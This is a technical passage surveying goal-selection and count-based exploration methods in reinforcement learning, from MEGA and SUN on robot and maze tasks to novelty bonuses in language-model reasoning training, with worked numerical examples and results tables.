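The assumption matters when a rare goal is also hard to reach. Suppose an agent that aims for the rarest area gets there only 10% of the time and otherwise ends up in the most common one. The expected value of −ln p is then 0.1 × 4.61 + 0.9 × 0.51 = 0.92. Aiming for the second-rarest area and always arriving would give 2.41, but the minimum-density rule still picks the rarest. When Pitis and colleagues estimated q in one maze instead of making the assumption, the agent needed slightly fewer steps, but their program took three times as long to run.

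MEGA fits a density model to the achieved goals, randomly samples 100 achieved goals as candidates, drops those the agent seems unlikely to reach, and picks the remaining candidate with the lowest density. After reaching the goal, the agent acts more randomly, much as Go-Explore does. Its chance of taking a random action rises by ten percentage points each time it reaches the goal in an episode.

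The table shows how often each rule would pick each of the four areas:

| Rule | 60% area | 30% area | 9% area | 1% area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past goals at random | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.5 | 45% | 32% | 17% | 6% |
| Skew-Fit, α = −1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| MEGA, rarest area among the candidates | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| MEGA, 100 random candidates | 0% | 0% | 37% | 63% |

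The last row differs from the one above it because a random sample of 100 past goals has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none from an area that holds 1% of them.

MEGA's extreme choices even out the visit history faster. Suppose the agent has made 10,000 visits in these proportions and makes 10,000 more, always reaching its goal. The rarest area's share of all visits rises from 1% to 13% if the agent picks the four areas equally often, and to 23% if it always picks whichever area is rarest at the time.

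### Switching to the real target

An agent with a task eventually has to stop widening its territory and practise the target. Pitis and colleagues' second method, OMEGA, decides at the start of each episode whether to pursue the real target or a MEGA goal. The probability of choosing the target, also called α but unrelated to Skew-Fit's exponent, is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\max\big(b + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{target}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{achieved}}),\,1\big)}$$

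with b = −3 in the experiments. If the agent has never achieved anything in the target region, the divergence is infinite and α is 0. As achieved goals begin to cover the region, the divergence falls and α rises.

Suppose the target is one of several areas, and the agent has made 0.1% of its visits there. The divergence is ln(1/0.001) = 6.91, so α = 1/(6.91 − 3) = 0.26, and the agent pursues the real target in 26% of episodes. If the share of visits rises to 1%, it pursues the target in 62% of episodes. Above about 1.8%, the divergence is below 4 and the agent always pursues the target. α can reach 1 in this way because b is negative. With b = 1, α would reach 1 only if the agent's whole history matched the target distribution, which doesn't happen because the history always contains many states near the start.

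### Four long tasks

Pitis and colleagues tested both methods on tasks that relabelling alone fails to solve:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Cross a 10 × 10 maze to the opposite corner without seeing the walls | 50 |
| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot to the far end of a U-shaped corridor | 500 |
| FetchPickAndPlace | Lift a box to a target at least 20 cm up | 50 |
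| FetchStack2 | Move two blocks and leave one on top of the other | 50 |

The experiments compared MEGA with five other ways of choosing goals: the real targets, past goals at random, past goals weighted by 1/p as in Skew-Fit with α = −1, goals of intermediate difficulty, and the goals with the lowest estimated value, which are usually the most distant. All agents used DDPG with relabelling and acted more randomly after reaching a goal. For the main results, the caption of the learning curves reports three runs per method, but the appendix reports five.

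In PointMaze, the MEGA and OMEGA agents reached the target corner after about 2,000 episodes. None of the other goal-selection rules solved the maze within a million steps. Weighting by 1/p kept the goals evenly spread, but most of them were in the interior, as in the toy example. Agents using the rules based on difficulty and distance went far in a few directions and skipped easier goals nearby that would have opened up new paths. This did less harm in AntMaze, which has no dead ends, and the difficulty rule did about as well as MEGA there.

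OMEGA also learned to stack two blocks without demonstrations or a hand-made series of easier tasks, and Pitis and colleagues believe this was the first time this had been done. MEGA by itself also learned to stack, but its performance began to deteriorate after about five million steps, when it was choosing goals off the edge of the table. OMEGA had switched to the real target by then.

The paper's best-known result is that its agents solved PointMaze almost 100 times faster than the earlier best method, which needed about 7.5 million steps to reach 90% success. They solved AntMaze about ten times faster. These speedups don't measure the effect of choosing rare goals alone, because the earlier method used PPO, which can't learn from old experience. On a smaller ant maze, plain relabelling and MEGA were both more than 1,000 times faster than older results, and Pitis and colleagues credit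 most of that speedup to the learning method. The comparison between goal-selection rules is better evidence because the agents otherwise shared nearly all their code, though Pitis and colleagues had tuned the shared settings on PointMaze with a MEGA agent.

In PointMaze, the agent learned much more slowly without the extra random actions after reaching a goal, so returning to a rare place is only part of the benefit. The agent also made very slow progress when the prediction error of a random network replaced the density model. Pitis and colleagues expect this kind of novelty estimate to work better in spaces with many dimensions than in their experiments, where goals consisted of two to six numbers.

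### What goals change compared with a bonus

Unlike a count bonus, the reward for reaching a goal does not depend on how often the agent has reached it before. A stored transition that ended at goal g therefore still counts as reaching g, however old it is. Visit counts affect only which goals the agent practises. The agent also needs no bonus weight β, because it never adds a novelty bonus to the task's reward.

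This stability is weaker when the goals are images. Skew-Fit's reward is a distance between learned codes, which change as the network trains. Aubret and colleagues warn that such changes can disrupt a policy so much that it no longer reaches its goals.

A goal-conditioned agent can also return to the frontier deliberately, which should make detachment less likely. A neural network can forget any goal it stops training on, so choosing diverse goals does not guarantee that an agent keeps its skills, although Aubret and colleagues write that such an agent does not forget them. To reduce forgetting, MEGA keeps every transition and relabels about a tenth of each training batch with goals from the agent's entire history.

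Getting back to the frontier still depends on the agent choosing the right goal. In the two-maze example, the cell at the abandoned western frontier has by far the lowest density, but it is one achieved goal out of 1.5 million. With 100 random candidates per choice, MEGA would sample it about once in 15,000 choices. Go-Explore, which keeps one entry per cell, would pick it in about a third of its rounds. MEGA works better when visits thin out gradually towards the edge, because the candidates then include some fairly rare goals.

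Goal selection also applies to fewer tasks than an exploration bonus does. Someone has to decide which features of a state make up a goal, and the task must consist of reaching that goal. Maximizing an Atari score, for example, does not mean reaching any single end state.

### Newer ways to choose

Later methods still have the agent practise at the frontier but often replace the minimum-density rule. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* looks for subgoals that are neither too familiar nor completely new. It measures how familiar a route is by multiplying N/(N + 1) over the states along it, where N is a state's visit count. A route through ten states with 9 visits each scores 0.35, and one with 99 visits each scores 0.90. The method drops subgoals that score above a threshold and gives some preference to the more familiar ones among the rest. After reaching a subgoal, the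 agent heads for the real target.

Its subgoals are state-action pairs, including actions the agent has never tried, such as opening the one unopened door in a familiar room.

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) defines a goal's difficulty as one minus the agent's recent success rate on it, and prefers goals of intermediate difficulty. This avoids goals that are rare because they are nearly impossible. But it can also pass over rare goals that are easy to reach, which was the weakness of the difficulty rule in PointMaze.

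*Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to visit a given set of desirable states evenly, and distinguishes this from expanding the frontier, which it attributes to MEGA. Relabelling is optional in this kind of curriculum. *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses both a start and a goal for each attempt, and trains with PPO because PPO works well with thousands of simulated environments in parallel.

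Some agents explore well without a curriculum. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) introduced the single-goal method that Bastankhah and colleagues later tried to explain. In one task, the agent had one goal throughout, shown as a picture of a block in the left-hand bin, and received no reward. It learned to move its hand, then to push the block, then to pick it up, before it had ever put the block in the bin. The skills came in order of difficulty, as they would in a curriculum. The paper says that its method "seems like it should be terrible at exploration", and that there is no clear theory of why it works so well.

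## Rare, reachable and relevant goals

The rarest goal an agent has achieved is worth practising only if the agent can reach it again and learns something useful by going there. MEGA's minimum-density rule tests for neither condition. It works when rare goals lie just beyond familiar ones, as they did in most of the tasks in the last section. But the agent may have reached a rare goal by luck and be unable to do so again, and even a goal it can reach may be irrelevant to its task.

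### Blocks on the floor

MEGA's performance declined after about five million steps of block stacking because it kept choosing goals that were hard to reach. The table has no walls, so the arm sometimes knocked a block onto the floor. Each place where a block landed became a very rare achieved goal. MEGA therefore kept choosing these goals, although the arm could hardly ever get a block there again. Pitis and colleagues report that in the tasks with an open table, MEGA reached its chosen goal in only about half of its training episodes. An agent that picked past goals at random almost always reached its goals.

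A goal can also be easy to reach from one starting point and impossible from another. One test environment in *SUN* has three unconnected rooms. The agent starts in the first or second room in 95% of episodes and in the third in 5%. Most of its rarest goals are soon in the third room, and a random sample of 100 past goals has a 99% chance of including at least one from that room. A rule based only on density will usually pick a goal there, which the agent can't reach in 95% of episodes.

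MEGA partly guards against unreachable goals by dropping every candidate whose estimated value is below a cutoff before it compares densities. The cutoff starts at −3, which corresponds to a goal about three steps away when the reward is −1 per step. It falls by 1, admitting slightly more distant goals, when the agent has reached its goal in more than 70% of the last ten training episodes, and rises by 1 when the success rate is below 30%.

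This cutoff depends on the agent's value estimates, which are least reliable for the goals the agent has seldom reached. The cutoff slightly slowed learning in PointMaze. In block stacking it sometimes prevented a collapse, but the deterioration after five million steps happened even with the cutoff in place.

### The same goals in different units

When goals are continuous, which goal is rarest depends on how the designer describes them. Suppose a robot's goals are speeds, and it has reached every speed from 0 to 1 metre per second equally often. The density is 1 at every speed, so MEGA has no basis for choosing between them. If the designer instead describes the same goals by the square of the speed, which is proportional to kinetic energy, the density at speed v becomes 1/(2v). This is 5 at 0.1 metres per second and 0.5 at 1 metre per second, so MEGA selects the fastest speed. The robot's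 experience is the same in both cases, but squaring moves the slow speeds closer together and the fast ones further apart.

Pitis and colleagues foresaw this problem but did not run into it. They suspect that much of MEGA's success came from goal spaces that were meaningful and relevant to the tasks, such as the position of a block. A good choice of goal space also protects the agent from the noisy television, because if goals record only the agent's position, a new picture on the screen isn't a new goal.

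### Difficulty and learning progress

An agent can also choose goals by estimating how often it would reach them, rather than by measuring how rare they are. Goal GAN, a 2018 method by Florensa and colleagues, targets goals of intermediate difficulty. In the version that Pitis and colleagues built for comparison, a network learns from recent attempts to predict the probability of reaching each candidate goal. The agent then picks the candidate whose probability is closest to 0.5. For example, it would choose a block position that it reaches 40% of the time over a spot on the floor that it reaches 2% of the time.

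This rule can fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a button switches a television to one of two channels at random. An agent trying to bring up the first channel succeeds half the time, however long it practises, so the goal always seems ideal by this rule.

SAGG-RIAC, a 2013 method by Baranes and Oudeyer, avoids this by applying learning progress to goals. It divides the goal space into regions, and the agent practises mostly in those where its performance is changing. On the two-channel television, performance stays at 50%, so there is no progress and little reason to practise.

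Learning progress is harder to measure when goals are images, because the agent hardly ever attempts the same goal twice. Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020), in *GRIMGEP*, therefore measure it for groups of similar images. Their program uses a pretrained object detector to describe each image and sorts the descriptions into clusters. For each cluster, it keeps a history of how close the agent came to its goals, and calculates the absolute learning progress:

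$$\mathrm{ALP} = \left|\,\bar h_{\text{early}} - \bar h_{\text{late}}\,\right|$$

The two terms are the average scores in the first and second halves of that history. If the scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the averages are 0.25 and 0.55, and the progress is 0.30. If the scores fall from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.6 and 0.5, the progress is also 0.30, so the agent returns to skills it is forgetting. The program uses a bandit algorithm that favours clusters with high progress to pick a cluster, then uses an ordinary novelty rule to pick a goal from it.

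Kovač and colleagues tested this in a simulated apartment with three rooms and 14 objects. One of the agent's actions turned on a television that showed random photographs from a set of 50,000. The test goals were 20 images of the other objects, and the score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the objects in the agent's final view matched those in the goal image. These are averages over 15 runs:

| Novelty rule | Score alone | Score with GRIMGEP | Television goals alone | Television goals with GRIMGEP |
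|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 0.15 | 0.48 | 80% | 10% |
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.25 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 45% | 10% |
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.75 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 23% | 15% |

Four-fifths of the count-based agent's goals were pictures it had almost no chance of producing again, and it forgot skills it had already learned.

Learning progress explains only part of the improvement. When the program picked clusters at random, the agent also avoided the television, because many clusters showed the clock in front of its starting point and few showed the television. But that agent practised mostly on the clock and rarely reached the other rooms, so learning progress helped by getting the agent to travel further from its starting point. The method relies on a detector trained on photographs of real objects, which limits it to realistic scenes.

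### Where estimates disagree

AdaGoal, introduced by Tarbouriech and colleagues in 2022, selects goals whose reachability the agent is uncertain about. Several networks separately learn how reachable each goal is, and the agent picks the goal on which their estimates vary most. For example, if four networks estimate 0.90, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.92 for one goal and 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 for another, the standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.27, so the agent picks the second goal.

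In principle, the networks should disagree little about goals the agent has mastered and goals that are clearly hopeless. But they agree that a goal is hopeless only after enough failed attempts, and *SUN* points out that each failed attempt uses up an episode without producing new data. In its tests, AdaGoal often chose unreachable goals and skipped the intermediate ones. AdaGoal's original version, for small environments, also limits the expected time to reach a goal and has a performance guarantee. The tests used the version for neural networks, which has no such limit.

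### Planning what happens after arrival

Reaching a rare goal may still be a waste of time if the goal is a dead end. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Goals for Exploration*, choose goals by what the agent is likely to discover afterwards. Their method, PEG, splits each episode into two halves. In the first half the agent pursues a goal g, and in the second it follows a separate exploration policy from wherever it has ended up. PEG picks the goal that maximizes

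$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^{E}(s_T)\big]$$

where s_T is the state at the end of the first half and V^E(s_T) is the novelty reward that the exploration policy expects to collect from there. To estimate this for each candidate, PEG runs the current policy inside a *world model*, a learned simulator of the environment.

Suppose the agent can reliably reach a rare dead end with an exploration value of 1. If it instead aims for a far corner that it has never reached, it gets to a junction with a value of 5 in 60% of attempts and finds nothing new in the rest. The expected value of aiming for the corner is 0.6 × 5 = 3, which is higher than the dead end's 1, so PEG chooses the corner as the goal. The corner can be a useful goal even if the agent can't reach it. In the experiments, PEG sometimes chose physically impossible goals, such as positions inside a wall, because trying to reach them took the agent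 somewhere useful.

Hu and colleagues compared PEG with MEGA and Skew-Fit, using the same world model and exploration policy for all three. Halfway through training in a maze for a four-legged robot, PEG had visited the farthest area about 68,000 times and MEGA about 3,000 times. Each goal specified all 29 numbers that describe the robot, while the original MEGA experiments used only the two for its position, so much of the rarity came from unusual leg positions. In a task that required stacking three blocks, PEG succeeded about 30% of the time and every other method close to zero.

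More surprisingly, an agent that had no goals and only followed the exploration policy did better than both MEGA and Skew-Fit on a simulated walking robot, so badly chosen goals can be worse than having no goals.

PEG's performance is limited by the quality of its world model, which is least reliable over long tasks. Hu and colleagues also expect that unsupervised methods like PEG won't succeed in a reasonable time when the goal space is extremely large, unless the agent has some information about the task.

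### A sense of direction

An agent with a single task has that information, because it knows its target. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, use it to choose among the goals the agent has already achieved. Their rule picks the goal g with the highest value of

$$\alpha\big[V(s_0,g) + \beta\,\sigma(s_0,g)\big] + (1-\alpha)\big[V(g,g^{*}) + \beta\,\sigma(g,g^{*})\big]$$

Here s₀ is the starting state and g\* is the target. V is the average estimate of several value networks, and σ is the standard deviation of their estimates. V(s₀, g) measures *achievability*, or how quickly the agent can get from the start to g. σ(s₀, g) measures *novelty*, on the assumption that the networks' estimates differ more for goals the agent doesn't yet reach reliably. The second bracket measures *relevance*, or how close g is to the target. The uncertainty in that bracket keeps the agent from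 committing too early to a direction based on wrong estimates.

Values are minus the number of steps, so −40 means 40 steps away. The table compares three goals with β = 1:

| Achieved goal | V(s₀, g) | σ(s₀, g) | V(g, g\*) | σ(g, g\*) | Score, α = 0.1 | Score, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the start | −5 | 1 | −80 | 5 | −67.9 | −11.1 |
| Frontier, away from the target | −40 | 10 | −110 | 10 | −93.0 | −37.0 |
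| Frontier, towards the target | −40 | 10 | −50 | 10 | −39.0 | −31.0 |

With α = 0.1, the agent practises at the frontier on the side of the target, while with α = 0.9 it stays near the start. If α were 1, the relevance term would vanish and the two frontier goals would tie for any β.

DISCOVER adjusts α during training to keep the success rate at about 50%. If the agent misses too many goals, α rises and the goals become easier, and if it reaches too many, α falls. Diaz-Bone and colleagues describe the adjustment this way, though their printed formula has the opposite sign.

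The agent has never reached the target, so its estimate of V(g, g\*) can come only from generalizing the distances it has learned between many other pairs of places. Pitis and colleagues had argued that an agent often lacks a useful sense of direction, and that straight-line distance can lead it into dead ends. A learned distance can account for walls, at least where the agent has encountered them.

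### What the bound says

Diaz-Bone and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the number of episodes before the target comes within the agent's reach is at most on the order of

$$\frac{D\,d^{2}}{\kappa^{3}}$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor that depends on α. D is the number of steps from the start to the target under the best policy, d is the number of features that describe the values, and κ is how far the set of achievable goals can expand at a time. Doubling the distance doubles the bound, doubling the number of features quadruples it, and doubling the rate of expansion divides it by eight. The omitted factor is smallest when α is about 0.1, which roughly matches the average that DISCOVER settled on in the experiments.

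The size of the goal space doesn't appear in the bound because a path to the target is a line, however many dimensions the space has. An undirected method has to cover the whole space. If the space is ten cells across, that means about 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions, however. The values must be linear in features the agent already knows, the goals must include the best path to the target, and the agent must have a fixed minimum chance of reaching any goal that is close enough to one it has already achieved. It must also receive noisy but informative feedback about the distance from each practice goal to the target. This last assumption gives the agent information about which goals lead toward the target, which it is supposed to learn for itself, and nothing guarantees that the assumption holds for a neural network.

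### Mazes in six dimensions

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested whether networks acquire this sense of direction in practice. They generated random mazes with two to six dimensions and measured how many steps each agent needed to reach the target in 10% of attempts, with a limit of 50 million steps. Undirected methods, including MEGA and DISCOVER without its relevance term, eventually succeeded in two dimensions but consistently failed in more than three. Full DISCOVER succeeded in up to six.

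DISCOVER also learned faster than the other goal-selection rules in a maze for a four-legged robot and in a task where a robot arm moved a cube. In the arm task, an agent that always pursued the real target did better than some undirected methods. The cube could end up almost anywhere, so those methods spent their time on positions irrelevant to the target.

Replacing the learned distance to the target with a hand-made one, or with one learned in a similar maze, helped only slightly in the robot maze, so the agent seems to learn mostly by itself which direction to go. But it has to train several value networks, which would take a lot of compute if the networks were large.

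### Dividing value by count

An agent without a target has no use for relevance but still needs goals that are both rare and reachable. Adding the two measures, as DISCOVER does with achievability and novelty, requires a weight β that suits their scales. *SUN*, published in September 2026, instead divides one by the other:

$$\mathrm{SUN}(g \mid s) = \frac{V(s,g)}{n_g}$$

Here n_g is the number of times the agent has visited g. V(s, g) is the expected value of γ^τ, where τ is the number of steps the agent takes to reach g from its current state s. If the agent never reaches g, γ^τ counts as zero, so V is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, V is about 0.9 if the agent always reaches g in 10 steps, and about 0.4 if it always takes 91.

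Three candidates show how the rule works:

| Candidate | Value | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close and familiar | 0.9 | 300 | 0.003 |
| Farther and rare | 0.4 | 10 | 0.040 |
| Unreachable and rarest | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent picks the second goal. A rule based only on reachability would pick the first, and one based only on density would pick the third.

The score is the return the agent could expect if reaching g paid a single reward of 1/n_g. A high value also guarantees a reasonable chance of arriving soon:

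$$\Pr[\tau \le n] \;\ge\; V(s,g) - \gamma^{\,n+1}$$

The probability of reaching the second candidate within 160 steps is at least 0.4 − 0.99¹⁶¹ = 0.20, even if the travel time varies greatly between attempts.

These properties hold for exact values, but the agent has only a network's estimates. If the network gave the unreachable goal a value of 0.05 instead of 0, the goal's score would be 0.05 and the agent would choose it. Dividing by a small count magnifies small errors. In the two test environments with unreachable areas, including the value in the score cut the share of unreachable goals to about an eighth of its level with novelty alone.

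The discount factor γ implicitly sets the weight between rarity and distance in this rule. With γ = 0.99, a goal with half as many visits as another scores higher even if it is up to 69 steps farther away. That is a large part of an episode of 100 or 200 steps, so with exact values the score would mainly filter out unreachable goals and rank the rest by rarity. Changing γ would change this balance, but it would also change how the agent learns its values.

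### Counting neighbours

SUN scores 256 candidates each time it chooses a goal, so the counts must be quick to look up. For each state in the replay buffer, the program stores the number of states within a radius ρ, including the state itself. When the agent adds a new state, the program finds its neighbours, gives the new state a count of one more than their number, and adds 1 to each neighbour's count.

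Suppose the buffer holds positions 0, 0.1 and 0.9, and ρ is 0.25. Their counts are 2, 2 and 1. A new state at 0.2 has two neighbours, so its count is 3. The counts at 0 and 0.1 also rise to 3, while the count at 0.9 stays at 1. Looking up a count later requires no calculation.

The program divides each feature by its interquartile range so that a few extreme states don't distort the distances. This removes differences in units, but not the distortion from squaring a speed. The radius has to grow with the number of features, because halving the radius shrinks the neighbourhood by a factor of 4 in two dimensions and 256 in eight. If the radius is too small, almost every state has a count of 1 and the score depends only on reachability. The agent then chooses its current position as the goal, because that is the easiest place to reach, and stops exploring.

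*SUN* therefore describes counts, exact or approximate, as ineffective for images because nearly every image is unique. That is too sweeping, since the pseudo-counts of Bellemare and colleagues did guide an agent through *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone. But those counts came from a density model that treated a screen as partly familiar if it resembled earlier ones, and a fixed radius around a raw image measures similarity much less well.

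### Changing goals in mid-episode

Most of the other methods choose one goal at the start of an episode and keep it until the agent arrives. SUN checks at every step whether the goal is still a good choice. If the agent is making progress, the estimated value should rise. For the second candidate above, ten steps in the right direction should raise it from 0.40 to 0.44. If the estimate falls below what it was when the agent chose the goal, the agent drops the goal and chooses again from a new sample.

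One test environment has a room that the agent can enter by accident but can't leave. An agent committed to a goal outside the room wastes the rest of the episode, while SUN switches to a goal inside. Reselecting the goal at every step would also solve this problem, but an agent with unreliable estimates then switches goals so often that it moves almost at random.

*SUN* tested these choices in 13 environments, including grid worlds, mazes and robot tasks, with 20 runs of each. The score is the agent's coverage of the goal space, averaged over the whole of training. These are means over the middle half of all runs:

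| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| SUN | 0.860 |
| SUN, adding value and novelty | 0.841 |
| SUN, choosing again at every step | 0.835 |
| SUN, one goal per episode | 0.825 |
| AdaGoal | 0.787 |
| DISCOVER without relevance | 0.742 |
| Random actions | 0.402 |

With one goal per episode and no switching, SUN still had slightly more than half of its lead over AdaGoal. The gap was larger in some tasks. In the hill-climbing car task, SUN scored 0.645, AdaGoal 0.481 and DISCOVER 0.366.

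The agents in this comparison had no target, so DISCOVER ran without its relevance term, the term that made the difference in the six-dimensional mazes. The comparison therefore does not show that SUN is better than DISCOVER at reaching a given target, which is what DISCOVER was built for. The methods were compared on coverage and evenness of visits in 13 environments, and a method other than SUN had the best average in four of the 26 comparisons. MEGA was not tested.

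SUN scores only the end of a route, so it doesn't distinguish a route through many new places from a shorter one through familiar places. PEG has a similar limitation in the first half of its episodes, because it scores only what the agent might find after that.

### Goals that are unsafe

Pitis and colleagues also saw the blocks on the floor as a warning that an agent that sets its own goals without constraints may start to set unsafe ones. Kovač and colleagues similarly note that GRIMGEP has no bias towards morally or socially acceptable behaviour, and say that designers should combine such methods with ways of aligning them with human preferences.

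Checking for reachability does little to prevent this, because damage is often easy to cause. Suppose a household robot has broken a vase once. The broken vase has a count of 1, and if the robot is standing beside another vase, the value of breaking that one too might be 0.9. The SUN score is then 0.9, more than twenty times that of the winning candidate above. PEG would also favour breaking things if the pieces gave the exploration policy new observations. DISCOVER would not favour breaking the vase if the vase were irrelevant to the target, but it would if the shortest route to the target required breaking it.

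In a simulator, anything the agent breaks is restored at the next episode. A designer training a real robot could leave vases out of its goal descriptions, so that it never aims to break one. But the robot would then get the same score for a route that knocks over a vase as for one that goes around it.

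## Counting in language-model training

A language model that learns to solve problems by trial and error also has a sparse reward. In the usual setting, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks their final answers. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, however good the reasoning was before the mistake. An exploration bonus could help, but researchers first have to decide what counts as a visit when every state is a piece of text.

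### How training narrows the range of solutions

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm, compares a group of solutions to the same problem. Each solution has an *advantage*, which determines how much training raises or lowers its probability. The advantage is the solution's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

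Researchers measure the range of solutions with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k solutions is correct. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@32 is 97%. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never solve the second, pass@1 rises to 50% but pass@32 falls to 50%.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, observed this narrowing during training. They compared all the solutions a model wrote during training with an equal number from the *base model*, the model before this training. The model in training solved problems faster at first, but the base model eventually solved more of them. The model in training also gave fewer different answers to problems it had never solved. GRPO gets no signal from those problems, so the loss of variety must have spread from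 the problems the model had solved.

### What counts as a visit

In the formulation of Yang and colleagues, each new token turns one state into the next, and the same token always leads to the same new state. The text only gets longer, so no state recurs within a solution. Two solutions share states only up to the first token where they differ. With just two plausible tokens at each of 100 positions, there are about 10³⁰ possible texts, so exact counts are as useless here as they were for game screens. The alternatives group texts in different ways:

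| What the method compares | When two solutions count as the same | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The text is identical | Almost everything is new |
| Final answers | The answers are equivalent | Different methods can give the same answer |
| Hidden representations | The model's internal vectors are similar | The vectors may record irrelevant details |
| Whole lines of reasoning | A summary of the full text is similar | A paraphrase may look new |

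### Counting final answers

When Song and colleagues sampled heavily from the base models, they found fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average. A simple table can hold that many counts. Their first bonus for giving answer a to problem x is

$$b(x,a) = \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\Big\}$$

where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given that answer during training. The bonus affects only the reasoning tokens, because the model could otherwise earn it by attaching an unusual answer to its usual reasoning.

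With this bonus, the model solved more training problems but did not consistently do better on test problems. The square-root bonus allows for chance errors, but here a wrong answer is wrong every time, and the fourth attempt at it still earns about half the original bonus. Song and colleagues suspect that these repeated mistakes hurt the model's performance on new problems.

A better version subtracts a constant from the bonus. If the constant is 0.5, an answer with fewer than four visits gets a bonus and one with more than four gets a penalty. The method drops this term when every answer in the group is correct, because it would otherwise penalize the right answer for appearing often.

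Another version ignores history and penalizes repetition within a group of n solutions:

$$b_i = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\{a_i=a_j\}$$

If five of eight solutions give the same answer, each of the five loses 0.5. The historical count corresponds to lifelong novelty and the group penalty to episodic novelty, and each fails in a similar way to its counterpart. The historical count can reward eight identical answers if that answer has been rare so far, while the group penalty does not discourage giving the same eight different answers every time.

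Song and colleagues trained two models on 3,840 mathematics problems of medium difficulty. These are average results on four sets of test problems at the end of training, over three runs:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, pass@1 | Llama-3.1-8B, pass@32 | Qwen-2.5-7B, pass@1 | Qwen-2.5-7B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 19.6% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| Count bonus | 20.8% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
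| Count bonus minus a constant | 24.2% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Penalty for repetition | 22.7% | 41.0% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

For Llama, the higher pass@32 reflects a slower decline. Without a bonus, pass@32 peaked at 47.4% and then fell to 36.2%. With the constant subtracted, it peaked at 44.8% and fell to 39.3%.

Song and colleagues also analyse a bandit problem with K lines of reasoning but only m possible answers. Counting answers does not help in the worst case, where regret can still grow with K. But if learning about one line of reasoning carries over to all others with the same answer, regret after T rounds grows only as √(mT log T). The method therefore relies on the model to generalize in this way. It also needs problems with few possible answers, and it can't distinguish two correct solutions that use different approaches.

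### Novelty in hidden representations

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compare solutions through the model's *hidden states*, the internal vectors from which it predicts each next token. They average these vectors over the whole solution to get a feature vector h, and apply the elliptical bonus from E3B:

$$r_i = r_i^{\mathrm{e}} + \beta\, h_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{k} h_j h_j^{\top}$$

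The sum covers all k solutions in the group, including the one being scored, which keeps the elliptical term between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, if six of eight solutions share a one-hot feature and the other two each have their own, the term is 0.16 for each of the six and 0.91 for each of the other two. The method rebuilds the matrix for every batch, so an approach the model used often in earlier batches still counts as new if only one solution in the current group uses it.

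Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with this bonus. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model did as well with 80 attempts per problem as the GRPO model did with 256. Another method, which rewards solutions to which the current model assigns low probability, was slightly better with few attempts and worse with more than 64.

They also used the same measure, without any training, to choose which of many candidate solutions to check. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved the number of checks needed to find a correct solution by over 50% on four of five tasks. The model still has to write all the candidates, but the method could be valuable where checking is expensive. In a test with protein sequences, the average number of candidates checked before finding a plausible one fell from 240 to 7, although the checks were computer predictions rather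 than laboratory tests.

The weakest models gained nothing from this selection or did worse with it. Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, for example, may not represent solutions well enough for distances between its vectors to be informative.

### A coin-flip count for every token

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) introduces MERCI, a method that estimates visit counts during training. MERCI attaches a coin-flip network to a second copy of the language model. The network takes the hidden state at each token as input and estimates 1/N̂, where N̂ is the pseudo-count.

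The next state is certain once the model has chosen a token, so the only uncertainty is about the reward. Zhang and colleagues show that the uncertainty of a whole solution is then at most the sum of the variances at its tokens. They therefore add up the values of 1/N̂ before taking the square root. For 100 tokens with a pseudo-count of 1 each, this gives 10, whereas adding up 100 separate square-root bonuses would give 100. The formula they use in training also divides by the solution's length l:

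$$B = \sqrt{\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{1}{\hat N_i}}$$

The set I contains the tokens that remain after MERCI drops low-scoring and isolated ones. If 100 of 400 tokens remain and each has a pseudo-count of 4, B is 0.25. Dividing by l prevents a longer solution from getting a larger bonus just for its length.

MERCI converts B into an addition to the advantage and caps that addition at a fraction of the advantage's absolute value. With a 50% cap, an advantage of 1.73 can rise to at most 2.60, and one of −0.58 to at most −0.29, so the bonus can't make training encourage a wrong solution. But if every solution in a group is wrong, every advantage is zero and so is the cap, which means the model gets no bonus on problems it has yet to solve.

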